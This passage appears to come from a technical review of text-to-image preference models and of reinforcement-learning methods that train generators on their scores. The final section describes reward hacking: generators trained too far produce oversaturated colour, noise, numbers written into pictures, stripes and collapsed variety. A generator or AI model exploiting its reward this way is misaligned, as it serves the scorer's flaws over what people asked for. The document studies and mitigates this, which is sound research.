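The standard test of a preference model measures how often it gives the higher score to the image a person chose, using comparisons left out of its training. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the human "experts" and 56.8% for the LAION predictor.

Random guessing scored 56.8% on this test, the same as the LAION predictor. Kirstain and colleagues give one point for the right answer, including a correctly predicted tie, and half a point if only the person or only the model declares a tie. A likely reason for the matching scores is that each model's threshold for declaring a tie could be adjusted, and a model with no useful information scores best by declaring one every time. If 13.6% of the test pairs were ties, that strategy earns 13.6 + ½ × 86.4 = 56.8. On this reading, the LAION predictor,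 which ignores the prompt, was of no use in predicting what the app's users would pick.

PickScore's 2.5-point lead over people is small relative to the sampling error. The test set has 500 comparisons, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to about two points.

Ma and colleagues later compared eight scorers on four test sets. For Pick-a-Pic, they reused the figures Kirstain's team had published for the older models, so random guessing would score 56.8% on that set, compared with 50% on the other three.

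| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPS v3 test | HPS v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 60.8% | 57.1% | 48.6% | 65.1% |
| LAION predictor | 56.8% | 57.4% | 59.9% | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 65.1% | 58.6% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 61.6% | 65.6% | 79.8% |
| HPS v1 | 66.7% | 61.2% | 63.8% | 77.6% |
| HPS v2 | 63.8% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
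| MPS | 63.1% | 67.5% | 64.3% | 83.5% |
| HPS v3 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 76.9% | 85.4% |

ImageReward beats PickScore on its own annotators' choices, and PickScore wins by nine points on its own users' choices, so each model has learned the preferences of its own group. The HPS v2 column is also odd, because the LAION predictor gets 76.8% without reading the prompt. That set mixes images from old and new generators, so many of its pairs probably contain one image that is plainly worse to look at.

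In another experiment, Ma and colleagues separated the effect of the labels from that of the network by training the seven-billion-parameter HPS v3 design on one older dataset at a time. Trained on Pick-a-Pic alone, it scored 70.6% on the Pick-a-Pic test, against 70.5% for the far smaller PickScore. Trained on ImageReward's data alone, it scored 65.5% on ImageReward's test, against 65.1% for ImageReward itself. The better network therefore added almost no accuracy when the labels were the same. It did help with the new data, since with the full training mixture CLIP scored 63.5% on the HPS v3 test and the VLM scored 76.9%.

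HPS v3 also departs slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. Its network outputs a bell curve of possible scores for each image instead of a single score, and the predicted probability that one image beats the other is averaged over both curves. If the curves for images A and B are centred on 2.0 and 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that A wins is about 68%, compared with 73% for single scores of 2.0 and 1.0. A wider curve represents more uncertainty about an image without changing its average score. This change raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on the HPS v3 test and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic.

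### How a model can beat a person

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman", but a model can predict preferences better than people do simply by learning the majority view. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B. A model that always answers A is right for 70% of individuals. A randomly chosen person who answers by personal taste agrees with another randomly chosen person in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. The model is twelve points more accurate, even though it has no information about the individual whose choice it predicts. The human judges in Pick-a-Pic had a further disadvantage, as the team points out, because they did not know what the user had wanted from the prompt.

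A small agreement study by Xu, Liu and colleagues mostly fits this explanation. On 778 pairs, the researchers agreed with individual annotators 65.3% of the time but with the annotators' majority 73.4% of the time. The agreement rate was also 65.3% between two annotators and between ImageReward and an annotator. However, annotators matched their own majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than they matched one another. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others and may have been calculated differently.

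A model of average taste can predict a person's choices more often than two people agree with each other, but its accuracy can't exceed the average size of the majority. Where people split 60 to 40, no score based only on the image and the prompt can be right more than 60% of the time.

A preference model can reach that ceiling and still be a poor training target. Its test comparisons use images from the same generators as its training comparisons, but a generator trained against it moves away from those images. Accuracy also depends only on which image scores higher. A model that scores the right image 0.1 higher and one that scores it 5 higher are equally accurate, but the second gives a generator a much larger reward for whatever produced the difference.

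Small systematic errors, like the bias toward warm light in the grey lake example, barely affect a scorer's measured accuracy, because two images from the same generator are usually about equally warm. A similar bias toward vivid colour may explain why Ma and colleagues got oversaturated pictures when they used PickScore to select and refine images over several rounds. They were promoting a rival scorer, and their evidence is a set of example pictures, but the users whose preferences PickScore learned did prefer images made with high guidance.

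PickScore's successes are on an easier task. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each prompt and had different scorers select one. Human judges preferred PickScore's selection to the LAION predictor's in 85.1% of cases. Ranking whole generators is easier still, because errors on single pairs average out. On the HPS v3 benchmark, the LAION predictor gets only 59.9% of pairs right, yet its ranking of eleven generators correlates at 0.76 with the human ranking, compared with 0.94 for HPS v3.

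### Visual reasoning in the newest models

A preference model can't reliably judge whether an image fits a prompt for four stop signs unless it can tell four from five. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by giving each scorer one image and two captions, instead of the usual one caption and two images. One caption is correct and the other contains an error, such as a wrong count or two objects swapped, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

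On average over these tests, ImageReward got 68.5%, HPS v2 66.3% and PickScore 63.8%, while CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, got 68.2%. On questions about where things are, most of the older models scored at about chance. HPS v3 did better, at 76.5%, but Qwen2.5-VL, an untrained VLM of the same size, got 89.4% when Su and colleagues asked it whether each image was a good image of the caption. They conclude that training on preferences had eroded an ability the network already had. Their comparison is flawed because they assume HPS v3 started from Qwen2.5-VL, while Ma's team names the earlier Qwen2-VL. But a cleaner experiment leads to the same conclusion. Qwen3, a two-billion-parameter VLM, fell from 85.4% to 78.4% after Su and colleagues trained it on ImageReward's comparisons.

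Their explanation is that two images for one prompt usually differ in beauty as well as correctness, and beauty is easier to learn. A score can be split into a part that depends only on the image and a part for how well the image fits the prompt. For example, a beautiful picture with the wrong number of boats might get 3.0 for looks and 0 for fit, while a plain, correct one gets 1.0 for each. The model then scores them 3.0 and 2.0 and predicts that 73% of people will choose the incorrect picture. If 73% do, the prediction already matches their choices, so minimizing the loss does not teach the model to count.

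Gentler training didn't solve the problem. Changing fewer of the network's weights preserved a little more visual ability but lowered preference accuracy somewhat. Blending the trained network with the original one helped with neither. Training the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of a separate score kept most of the visual ability but lowered preference accuracy by about two points.

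Su and colleagues succeeded by using new data. They took existing sets of images with questions about colours, positions and counts, and turned them into about 37,000 "CrossPairs", which share an image and differ in the caption. Because the image is the same, the score for its looks cancels. If an image scores 3.0 for looks, and its fit is 0.5 with the right caption and 0 with the wrong one, the difference is (3.0 + 0.5) − (3.0 + 0) = 0.5. Only a more accurate score for fit can therefore reduce the loss on these pairs. They mixed the CrossPairs with about 120,000 pairs from ImageReward.

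The model predicted 66.3% of the held-out choices in ImageReward's test set both with and without CrossPairs. On the caption tests, it scored 85.3% with CrossPairs and 78.4% without. Preference models that predict human choices equally accurately can therefore differ considerably in what they detect.

The difference also appears in generated images. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right colours, numbers and places, using the CrossPairs model to select the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo gave 64.5% correct, against 62.4% for the next-best scorer. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned generators on the scores, the CrossPairs model again did better than HPS v3, which has slightly higher accuracy on ImageReward's choices. GenEval tests roughly the skills that CrossPairs teach, so this is evidence about following prompts, not beauty. Su and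 colleagues also noticed that HPS v3 pushed a generator toward photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces, in one case when the prompt had asked for a flat vector logo on white.

Conversely, reading a picture well doesn't make a model good at predicting taste. The two untrained VLMs got 55.3% and 56.6% on ImageReward's choices, no better than the LAION predictor. UnifiedReward, a newer VLM-based scorer that writes its ratings in words, got 60.0%. A version that reasons at length before answering got 53.6%, but its developers had trained it only to compare two images, and Su and colleagues asked it to rate one.

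Accuracy on ImageReward's test set has risen only slightly, from 65.1% for ImageReward in 2023 to between 66% and 68% for MPS, HPS v3 and the CrossPairs model. This is about the rate at which two of the annotators agreed. More comparisons of the same kind probably won't raise accuracy much. Xu, Liu and colleagues gained only two points by increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000.

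To improve much further, a preference model has to predict the choices of individual users. Pick-a-Pic makes this possible because it records an anonymous identifier for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 users with the most comparisons, sets aside 50 comparisons from each for testing, and fits a separate reward for each user to the rest.

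## How a score is used to train or filter an image generator

Choosing images by their scores is fairly simple, but using the scores to change a generator's weights is harder, because the generator makes each image in dozens of steps and the scorer rates only the finished image. The main methods of 2025 and 2026 use reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes a batch of images, the scorer rates them, and training makes images like the highly rated ones more likely.

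### Filtering data and picking winners

Stable Diffusion v1.4 finished its training on the LAION-Aesthetics subset with scores above 5, after earlier stages on a broader range of captioned web images. In effect, a filter multiplies each image's squared error in training by a weight:

w = 1 if score ≥ c, otherwise 0

where c is the cut-off, so all the images that pass count equally. Scoring is cheap compared with training a generator.

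A developer can also filter a generator's own output and train on what is left. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 10,000 images per round, keeping roughly the top tenth for each prompt. They also tried a smooth weight that rises with the score r:

w = e^(βr) / Z

β sets how steeply the weight rises, and Z is a constant that makes the weights add up to one. The two schemes raised scores about equally well.

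Best-of-n selection requires no training, but every request involves generating n images and discarding all but one. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 8 images is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. Generating 64 images takes eight times as much computation as generating 8. Xu, Liu and colleagues, who used ImageReward to pick the best of 64, considered the approach too inefficient for practical use and looked for a way to train the generator instead.

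### Gradients through the scorer

A learned scorer is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its output would change if any pixel changed slightly. The generator is a network too, and the calculation can continue back to its weights:

∂score/∂weights = ∂score/∂image × ∂image/∂weights

Every image then comes with a direction for improvement, so training needs relatively few images. The last factor is difficult to calculate because an image made in 40 steps comes from 40 successive runs of the network, and the calculation needs the intermediate results from every run. *DPOK* (2023) rejects this approach for large models because it uses too much memory and can be numerically unstable.

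ReFL, the method that Xu, Liu and colleagues developed for ImageReward, runs the sampler normally up to a randomly chosen step between the 30th and the 40th, has the network estimate the clean picture directly from there, and scores that estimate. The gradient passes back through only this one step. The team chose the range by scoring the estimates at every step. The scores were all low before step 15, and they reliably separated good results from bad ones only after step 30. Always using the final step made training unstable. ReFL also keeps some of the original training loss, on ordinary captioned images, to prevent rapid overfitting.

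Two other methods from 2023 pass the gradient back through more denoising steps. DRaFT passes it through the last few steps, and AlignProp saves memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. All three methods require a scorer with usable gradients, so people's votes can't serve directly as the score.

ReNO, from 2024, applies the same gradient to the starting noise rather than the weights, using the noise update from the first section. It works with one-step generators, which keeps the calculation short, but each picture still takes tens of seconds. Steering a generator that uses many steps is slower. Black and colleagues tried universal guidance, which applies the scorer's gradient during sampling. It took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for normal sampling. It raised the average LAION score for the prompt "wolf" from 5.95 to 6.14, while their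 fine-tuned generator reached 6.63 at normal speed.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

That generator was trained with DDPO, a policy gradient method that needs no gradient from the scorer. Policy gradient methods try random variations and raise the probability of those that led to high scores. This requires knowing how probable each variation was, but a diffusion model can reach the same picture by countless routes, so nobody can calculate the picture's exact probability.

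Black and colleagues instead treat each denoising step as a decision. Their sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction μ, with a known spread σ. The probability of a single step is therefore easy to calculate:

log p(next image) = −‖next image − μ‖² / 2σ² + constant

Training adds up the following quantity over all the steps and moves the weights in that direction:

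score × ∇ log p(next image)

Raising log p moves μ toward the value that was randomly drawn, so DDPO shifts the network's predictions toward the draws that preceded high scores. Black and colleagues first subtract the prompt's average score from each image's score and divide by the prompt's standard deviation, so below-average images shift the predictions away from the draws that preceded them. The scorer can be any program that returns a number, and one of their rewards was the size of the compressed image file. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher scores than either method of weighting the generator's own output.

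DPOK, from the same month, adds a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. DPOK in effect maximizes

α · score − β · KL(fine-tuned generator, original generator)

with α and β setting the weight of each part. The aim is to prevent the generator from overfitting to the scorer and losing skills it already had. The KL divergence between the two generators' finished pictures is too hard to calculate, but it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so DPOK penalizes that sum.

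### Learning from pairs without a scorer

Diffusion-DPO skips the scorer and trains the generator directly on people's choices, such as those in Pick-a-Pic. It adds the same noise to the chosen and the rejected image and checks how well the generator predicts each one, compared with its original version:

gain = original generator's squared error − current generator's squared error

loss = log(1 + e^(−β[gain on chosen − gain on rejected]))

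This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the gain in place of a score. The loss falls when the generator gets better at reconstructing the chosen image than the rejected one. The fixed original version helps keep the generator from drifting too far, much as it does in a KL penalty.

Training on stored pairs of images takes less compute because the generator doesn't have to make any images as it trains. For the same reason, people's choices between those pairs don't cover new faults that the generator develops during training. If it starts to draw every boat in orange light, the stored pairs may not include an example.

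### Why the sampler has to be random

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), developed for language models, compares several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow models, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

A language model picks each word at random from probabilities it has calculated. A flow model normally makes only one random choice, the starting noise, and then follows the estimated velocity along a fixed route. This causes two problems for GRPO. Each step has only one possible outcome, so there is no simple bell curve from which to calculate its probability. The generator also produces no variations along the route for GRPO to reinforce.

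Flow-GRPO solves both problems by adding fresh noise at every step while keeping the overall distribution of pictures the same. In the notation of the first section, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture, the network's velocity v implies an estimate of the noise still in the blend:

n = xₜ − t·v

A step of length Δ is then

next x = xₜ + [v − σ²/(2(1 − t)) · n]·Δ + σ√Δ·z

where z is new random noise and σ sets its strength. With σ = 0, this is the ordinary sampler. Otherwise the last term adds new noise, and the term containing n removes some of the old noise to make room for it. Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, the blends at every t have the same distribution as before. With 40 steps, the random and the ordinary sampler gave images that looked equally good.

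Too little noise slowed training because the images in a group were too similar, and too much noise ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero.

Liu and colleagues generate each image in 10 steps during training and return to 40 afterwards. This made training more than four times as fast, although the 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colours. The method still works because it only compares images made in the same way, but the scorer rates images that are visibly worse than the ones users will get.

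### How scores become advantages

The number that multiplies each image's update in GRPO is its advantage:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a generator makes four images of a rowing boat, with scores of 5.2, 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4. The mean is 5.8, and the standard deviation is

√[(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²) / 4] = 0.447

The advantages are therefore about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely, and it weights the first and last images three times as heavily as the middle two.

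Now suppose four images of a hospital corridor score 5.80, 5.81, 5.82 and 5.83. The mean is 5.815 and the standard deviation is 0.0112. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to stop prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training, but it also removes all information about the size of the differences. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, the best boat would beat the worst one in 77% of comparisons and the best corridor would beat the worst in 51%, yet GRPO treats the two groups alike.

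How much harm this does depends on what causes the small differences. If they are random, their effects mostly cancel over thousands of prompts and only slow training down. If the scorer gives slightly higher scores to warm light, as in the grey lake example, the warmest corridor will usually score highest and the effects will add up. The problem probably grows during training, because as the generator's pictures become more alike, the scores within each group get closer together. One precaution is to filter prompts by the range of scores within a group, as Xu, Gao and colleagues do.

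GRPO also gives every step of an image the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. If an image scores well after seven helpful random steps and three harmful ones, training reinforces all ten. According to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, only a small part of each update therefore raises the reward, and the rest moves the generator in random directions that can gradually change its style. The alternative proposed there makes two slightly different images from the same starting noise and shifts the velocities at every step in the direction

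(score B − score A) × (image B − image A)

after adjusting for how much the images differ. A difference of 0.01 in score then has a hundredth of the effect of a difference of 1.

### What clipping and the KL penalty do

Generating images is the slow part of training, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the images no longer come from the current generator. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio

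ρ = probability of the step now / probability when the image was made

and maximizes, averaged over images and steps,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A) − β·KL

The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For an image with an advantage of 1.34, the first term grows as the step becomes more likely, until ρ reaches 1 + δ. The term is then constant, so it no longer changes the generator. For an image with an advantage of −1.34, the term grows as the step becomes less likely, until ρ falls to 1 − δ. If an update has moved a step's probability the wrong way, for example by making a low-scoring image more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped value, so the term can still correct the generator.

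Black and colleagues used clipping in DDPO with δ = 0.0001, which they describe as very small compared with values used in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains that clipping has no effect if a developer makes only one update per batch, because ρ is then always 1.

Clipping limits how far the generator moves from the version that made the current batch. It doesn't limit the total change, because hundreds of small moves can add up. The KL penalty does that by comparing the generator with its original version. Since both versions draw each step from bell curves with the same spread, the penalty has a simple form:

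KL = (Δ/2) · [1/σ + σt/(2(1 − t))]² · ‖v − v(original)‖²

It is the squared difference between the two velocity predictions, multiplied by a number that depends on the step. Most of the extra computation comes from running the original network alongside the new one.

Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by training with and without it. When the reward was GenEval, the test of objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% in both cases. The LAION score on other prompts fell from 5.39 to 4.93 without the penalty and to 5.25 with it. When the reward was PickScore, the PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, but the pictures converged on a single style without the penalty.

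In Liu's experiments, generators trained with a KL penalty took longer to reach nearly the same rewards as generators trained without it, but they kept their image quality. The penalty therefore did more than stopping training early would, although Black and colleagues had suspected from earlier work on language models that it might not. Reward hacking still occurred occasionally.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with simpler methods, using groups of the same size: fine-tuning on the best image in each group, weighting images by their scores, and applying DPO to the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO reached the highest rewards, and DPO on freshly generated images came second.

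### DanceGRPO

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, presents a similar method. It adds randomness in much the same way, but covers older diffusion models and video generators as well as flow models.

All the images in a DanceGRPO group start from the same noise, so their differences come entirely from the random steps, which training adjusts. Xue and colleagues found that separate starting noise made training on video unstable and led to reward hacking.

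DanceGRPO can also combine several scorers. PickScore values are usually above 20, while values of HPS v2.1, a later release of HPS v2, are around 0.3. If a developer simply added the two, PickScore would drown out the other. Xue and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each scorer and add those:

A = A(scorer 1) + A(scorer 2) + …

This gives the scorers equal weight for every prompt, even when one of them scores all the images almost the same and provides no useful signal.

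Xue and colleagues leave out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests. This seems to contradict Liu's results, but the two teams may have been looking at different effects. Xue's team also observed that different starting noise tended to produce similar images after training. A generator can lose variety in this way while its score keeps rising, so if they judged the penalty mainly by rewards, they could easily have missed its benefit.

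They also trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with several methods to raise HPS v2.1:

| Method | HPS v2.1 after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.239 |
| DPO on newly generated images | 0.241 |
| DDPO | 0.297 |
| ReFL | 0.357 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 |

These figures measure how well each method raises a score, not which one makes the best pictures. ReFL comes close to DanceGRPO, so passing gradients through the scorer is still competitive when the scorer is differentiable. DDPO always diverged on flow models.

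Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. With 32 prompts and 12 images for each, one round of DanceGRPO requires 384 images, so 300 rounds require about 115,000. Xue and colleagues used 32 H800 GPUs to train FLUX.1-dev, a flow model with 12 billion parameters. In another test, they generated up to 256 images per prompt and trained only on the 8 highest-scoring and 8 lowest-scoring. This raised the score in fewer rounds, but each round took more compute.

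### DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary training loss of a flow model instead of step probabilities. The method adds noise to a finished picture and trains the network to predict the velocity. Here the pictures come from the generator itself, and their scores determine whether the network should move toward them or away from them.

As in GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt. Each image gets a number m between −1 and 1, and from it a weight r between 0 and 1:

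m = clip((score − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)

r = (1 + m) / 2

Z is a scaling constant, for which Zheng and colleagues suggest the standard deviation of scores over all prompts. Let u be the true velocity from the noise to the finished picture, v the network's current prediction, and v(old) the prediction of the version that made the images. The method forms two mixtures:

v⁺ = v(old) + β[v − v(old)]

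v⁻ = v(old) − β[v − v(old)]

and minimizes

r·‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − u‖²

The first term rewards the network for moving toward the picture, and the second for moving away from it. For a single picture, some algebra shows that the loss is lowest at

v = v(old) + (m/β)·[u − v(old)]

An image with an average score has m = 0 and does not change the prediction. Training moves the prediction toward the path that leads to a high-scoring image and away from the path that leads to a low-scoring one. A smaller β makes these changes larger.

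If Z is the standard deviation over all prompts, say 0.5, the four boats get m = −1, −0.4, 0.4 and 1, while the four corridors get −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. The corridors then have almost no effect on training. The version of DiffusionNFT that Xu, Gao and colleagues describe uses each group's own standard deviation, which puts the two groups back on the same scale.

DiffusionNFT's loss uses only finished images and their scores, so the sampler doesn't have to be random and the program doesn't have to store the sampling steps. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in direct comparisons. Its GenEval score rose from 24% to 98% in about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%.

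When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which uses the low-scoring images, rewards collapsed almost at once, although training only on good answers works fairly well for language models. Stability also depends on how quickly the copy of the model that generates images is updated to match the copy being trained. Copying the new weights over after every round led to fast early progress and then collapse, so the team blends them in gradually.

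| | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per prompt | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Steps per image in training | 10 | 25 for FLUX, 50 for Stable Diffusion | 10, or 40 for best quality |
| Sampler | random | random | any |
| Data for an update | every step | a random 60% of the steps | finished image only |
| Limit on change | clipping, KL penalty | clipping | gradual blending of weights |

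*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rapid growth in work on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, including versions for video, speech and 3D objects. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict the average velocity over a stretch of the route from noise to image.

The methods also differ in how they handle classifier-free guidance, which combines predictions with and without the prompt. When Black and colleagues trained only the prompted prediction, the pictures got worse after the first round, probably because the guidance setting no longer suited the changed network. They solved this by training the combined prediction. Xue and colleagues switch guidance off for FLUX and keep it for Stable Diffusion, where it doubles memory use.

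Zheng and colleagues drop guidance entirely. Without it, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with a PickScore of 20.51, compared with 22.34 with guidance. Training on five rewards, including PickScore, raises the unguided score to 23.80. The LAION score, which was not one of the five, rises from 5.13 to 6.01. If a generator trained this way produces garish colours, its guidance setting can't be the cause.

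## Experiments in which generators exploit their scores

Training methods that raise a score efficiently also make the scorer's faults easy to see. Several research groups have trained generators too far, some on purpose, and described the resulting images.

### First observations in 2023

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION predictor as the reward. During training, the generator's images changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings, although no prompt asked for drawings. This probably happened because the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artwork. Scores also rose for animals outside the training prompts and, to a lesser degree, for objects such as toasters and coffee cups.

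Some viewers might prefer the drawings, but two of the team's other rewards led to clear failures. When the reward was the size of the compressed image file, the generator eventually produced noise, which compresses badly. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the reward came from a VLM's description of the picture, and the generator learned to write the number into the image. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

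*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) repeated the animal task with DRaFT, which uses the scorer's gradient. DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. The comparison used new DDPO figures from Black, because a bug had affected the aesthetic scores in the original DDPO paper. The pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Randomly switching off 95% of the scorer's connections during training didn't prevent this collapse. An extra reward for differences between images made them more varied, but also overly stylized and lower in aesthetic score.

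Training on HPS v2 made the pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. The average HPS v2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.354, while the best untuned generator in the comparison scored 0.279. Training on PickScore raised the HPS v2 score only to 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large. So most of the gain from training on HPS v2 was probably specific to that scorer.

Some of the changes were useful. After training on a mix of the three scorers, the generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original generator got right less than half the time. But it sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt called for a simple style.

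### One generator trained on several rewards

These were side observations in papers about training methods. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues published a study of reward hacking itself. They used two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about one and seven billion parameters. Janus-Pro builds a picture from a sequence of discrete codes, much as a language model writes words, instead of removing noise in steps.

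The team trained the models with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, using the prompts from an earlier project called T2I-R1. They repeated the training with four rewards:

- HPS v2;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the picture;
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt;
- HPS v2 and the detector together.

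Training on a single reward mostly raised measures of the same kind. Training on HPS v2 raised the HPS v2 and LAION scores, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and the measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS v2, the LAION score and DeQA, a scorer of technical quality. PickScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise steadily under any reward.

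The pictures also failed in different ways depending on the reward. HPS v2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour, with less accurate objects. The detector and ORM led to plain scenes arranged around one object, with less variety and realism. This is roughly as expected, since a lone object in a simple scene is easy to detect.

Every reward led to distorted objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers penalize such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair contained one picture that people judged sound and one they judged flawed, both for the same prompt. The researchers then measured how often each scorer rated the sound picture higher, counting a tie as half right.

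| Scorer | Sound picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
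| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, chance can shift a scorer's accuracy by about seven points either way. HPS v2 therefore could not be distinguished from guessing, and the LAION predictor tended to score the flawed picture higher. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, perhaps because its annotators had to look for malformed bodies.

Training on HPS v2 and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains on both kinds of measure, but the pictures were still oversaturated, and HPS v2 had more influence on the result. One possible reason for its greater influence is that the detector often gives two pictures the same score, as it did for 143 of the 202 pairs. Then only HPS v2 distinguishes between them.

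### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to supply the missing penalty. It asks the VLM Qwen2.5-VL whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and calculates

score = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.67.

The team used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the question put to the VLM, without changing the VLM's weights. A program collects pictures that the VLM misjudges, has a language model identify the errors and rewrite the question, keeps the versions whose answers best match the labels, and repeats the process. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements. The paper doesn't state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the pictures used to improve the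 question, so the 80% accuracy may be too high.

The team then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and trained again. The table shows results for the larger Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark where the VLM GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
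| HPS v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS v2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS v2 + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS v2 + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but usually lowered the aesthetic rating, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings also favour saturated pictures.

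Training on HPS v2 alone raised the larger model's aesthetic rating but lowered its realism and consistency, which fits the usual account of reward hacking. The same training raised all three ratings for the smaller model, including realism from 0.355 to 0.452, which doesn't fit that account. The smaller model started from a much lower level, so almost any training may have helped. Laidlaw's definition requires the trained model to do worse than the original, and by GPT-4o's ratings only the larger model did. Training on HPS v2 and the detector together improved all three ratings for both models, a better result than its description as a partial remedy suggests.

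### Stripes and changes of style under Flow-GRPO

Training can also spoil pictures in ways that don't raise the score. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, from March 2026, compares Flow-GRPO with the alternative that learns from pairs of slightly different images. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for up to 1,000 rounds with each method. They switched off both guidance and the KL penalty, which can hide differences between training methods. The main reward was

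PickScore + alignment / 10

where alignment is a VLM's probability, from 0 to 100, of answering "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt.

Under Flow-GRPO, the pictures improved slowly for about 500 rounds. After that, grid-like noise faded in and out. Strong horizontal stripes crossed nearly every picture at round 830 and were gone by round 835. The style also changed abruptly, and at rounds 670 and 1,000 most prompts produced simple cartoons.

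McAllister and colleagues call the stripes reward hacking, but they suspect that the reward weakly penalized the stripes, since these later disappeared. The stripes might be better described as drift, caused by the random part of Flow-GRPO's updates and only weakly corrected by the reward. The comparison with the paired method supports this reading, because that method never produced stripes with the same generator and reward, even after equally long training.

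The paired method failed in a different way. Its pictures looked best at around 200 rounds, but with much longer training they lost variety and became steadily more saturated. PickScore eventually fell too, even though it was part of the reward.

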